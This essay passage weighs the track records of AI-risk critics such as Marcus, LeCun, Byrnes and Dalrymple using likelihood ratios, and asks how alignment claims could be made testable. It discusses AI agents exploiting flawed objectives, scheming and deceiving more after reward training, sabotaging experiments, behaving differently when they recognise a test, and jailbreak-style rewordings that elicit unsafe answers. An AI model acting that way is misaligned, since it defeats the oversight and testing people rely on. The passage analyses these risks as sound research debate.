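Suppose that sound reasoning about architecture produces true claims 80% of the time and unsound reasoning does so 30% of the time. These numbers are invented, as is the following record. A critic makes eight independent claims, and two turn out to be true. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this record is under sound and unsound reasoning, is

(0.8/0.3)² × (0.2/0.7)⁶ ≈ 0.004.

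So the record is about 260 times more likely if the reasoning is unsound. But suppose the critic really had only four arguments and stated each of them twice. Both versions of an argument succeed or fail together, so the record is really one success in four:

(0.8/0.3) × (0.2/0.7)³ ≈ 0.06.

Now it is only 16 times more likely if the reasoning is unsound than if it is sound. This matters for the real critics because several of Marcus's complaints about hierarchy, transfer and inference come largely from one idea, that ordinary networks lack operations over variables. When networks learned to recombine familiar parts, this counted against all of these complaints at once, so treating each as a separate failure would exaggerate the evidence against him. Treating his repeated successes about hallucination as separate would likewise exaggerate the evidence in his favor.

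The effect on the critic's next claim is less dramatic:

| Initial confidence that the reasoning is sound | Initial chance that the next claim is true | After 2 successes in 8 | After 1 success in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 30% | 33% |
| 95% | 78% | 33% | 57% |

Whether the record contains eight claims or four matters a great deal to someone who began as a believer, but hardly at all to someone who began undecided. For both, the chance that the next claim is true stays at or above 30%, because unsound reasoning sometimes leads to true conclusions. A bad record can remove a reason to believe that alignment is hard, but it can't show that alignment is easy. If the next claim were that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, a 30% chance that it was true would still be alarming.

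The calculation also assumes that the old claims and the new one rest on the same reasoning. That is fair for Marcus, who says LLMs can't be aligned partly because they lack models of the world. It doesn't hold for Dalrymple and colleagues, whose point about testing would apply even to a network that could learn anything.

Byrnes's argument is in between. His fourth step claims a limit on what imitation can achieve, much like the claims that failed, and the 2026 results in mathematics make it harder to defend. But if rewards for success produced those results, he can say that LLMs are becoming the kind of system he fears. He had allowed for this in 2025 with a "somewhat-made-up" example. In it, a model's chance of finding a difficult proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ before training to 0.1% after learning to predict text, 1% after feedback on its answers, and 30% after training with automatic checks.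 On a logarithmic scale, about 95% of that improvement comes from learning to predict text. But the last stage makes the model 30 times more likely to succeed, and Byrnes agreed that if such training grew, people should worry more about deception. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on his fourth step being right, which also makes it hard to test with today's models. His third step rests on years of experience with agents that exploited flaws in their objectives, so the critics' failures hardly affect it.

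### From capability to alignment

The record applies most simply to alignment arguments that use a failed claim about capability as a premise. If someone argues that networks can't be aligned because they can't learn what harm is, a network that learns what harm is refutes the argument. The record also gives some reason to doubt the people who make such arguments, because someone who repeatedly underestimated what training could do for grammar and planning may be underestimating what it can do for honesty. Networks learned systematic generalisation largely through suitable practice, which nobody could have predicted from their architecture, and they might learn good conduct in the same way.

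A single success is enough to establish a capability. If a model fails to prove a theorem 999 times and then succeeds, its developers keep the proof and throw away the failures. But an agent that behaves well 999 times and then sabotages an experiment hasn't shown that it is safe. The critics' claims about reliability are therefore more relevant to alignment than their claims about limits, and the reliability claims have held up much better. Griffiths and colleagues, who argued that networks had overcome several supposed limits, also noted that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead LLMs to respond unsafely to dangerous requests.

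Rare failures also take a lot of testing to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. A car that averages one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of doing the same. It would take about three million failure-free miles to be 95% confident that the car fails less often than that, and the estimate would hold only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might, for instance, become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars.

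People also lack an agreed test of alignment. Mathematicians can agree on whether Lean accepts a proof, but they might disagree about whether an agent should warn investors against its user's instructions. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post, records LeCun comparing worry about superhuman AI today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects engineers to make AI safe through gradual refinement, as they did with aircraft. The comparison works for ordinary errors, but a capable AI system, unlike a jet engine, can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

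Dalrymple has changed his mind about both capability and alignment, for different reasons. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the British research agency where he ran a programme on proofs of safety, he said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for writing such proofs, since general models would probably soon be able to do much of the work. That was a judgement about capability, and the agency said it still believed in the programme's vision. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised systems into tools for mathematical checking. Ammann also thought governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind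 a verified "gatekeeper". This political judgement doesn't count against the original argument for proofs.

Dalrymple's view of alignment also changed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview, puts his estimate of the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he is optimistic partly because current models are more aligned than he anticipated, but it also quotes the objection that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with him, he thought about 14 years ago that minds might naturally be drawn towards good values. He later retracted this view but is now tempted to return to it. He was right to revise his view of alignment based on how models behave, but these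 models are much weaker than the ones he originally worried about.

### What a critic should say in advance

Reliability claims deserve more trust than limit claims, but they are also easier to get right, because almost any complex system sometimes fails. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune a model for common questions, but that there will always be a "long tail" of others on which it produces nonsense. This is more believable than his claim that LLMs can't be controlled. But he gave no rate, so his claim would be true whether a model failed once in ten questions or once in ten million. An agent that takes a billion actions would fail 100 million times at the first rate and 100 times at the second. A correct reliability claim also doesn't show that the critic's preferred remedy would do better.

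LeCun could make his claim much more informative by putting it like this:

> At the end of 2028, the best LLM agent, with any tools and training its developers choose, will break an explicit instruction in more than one in 10,000 office tasks it has not seen before. A planner with guardrail objectives will complete as many tasks and break instructions less than a tenth as often. I give this a probability of 80%.

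The numbers are only an example, but they rule out most excuses. He couldn't later say that an agent with a checker was no longer an LLM, or count the agent's failures as support for planners that failed just as often. Testers would need about 30,000 tasks without a violation to be 95% confident that the LLM agent's violation rate was below one in 10,000. They would also have to make the tasks hard to distinguish from real work.

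Byrnes could test part of his argument before superintelligence exists. He wrote in 2025 that training for success probably has an "exchange rate", in which developers gain competence but also get more scheming, though he didn't know whether better methods could eliminate the extra scheming. He could predict how much more often a model will deceive people after, say, ten times as much of this training, once developers have fixed the flaws that reward cheating. If deception didn't increase, he should become less confident that today's LLMs are heading towards ruthlessness, but this would be weaker evidence about a future system that never imitated people.

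Advocates of proofs can start with smaller systems. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Its designers could publish exactly which attacks the proof rules out, then invite people to break it. Success would show that the method works where the specification is clear, but not that anyone can specify what it means to treat a person honestly.

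Optimists should make similar commitments. *Alignment will happen by default* invites counter-evidence, but the phrase "basically happening" leaves unclear what would count. A useful version would state how often deployed agents would have to deceive their users or knowingly exceed their instructions for the claim to be abandoned.
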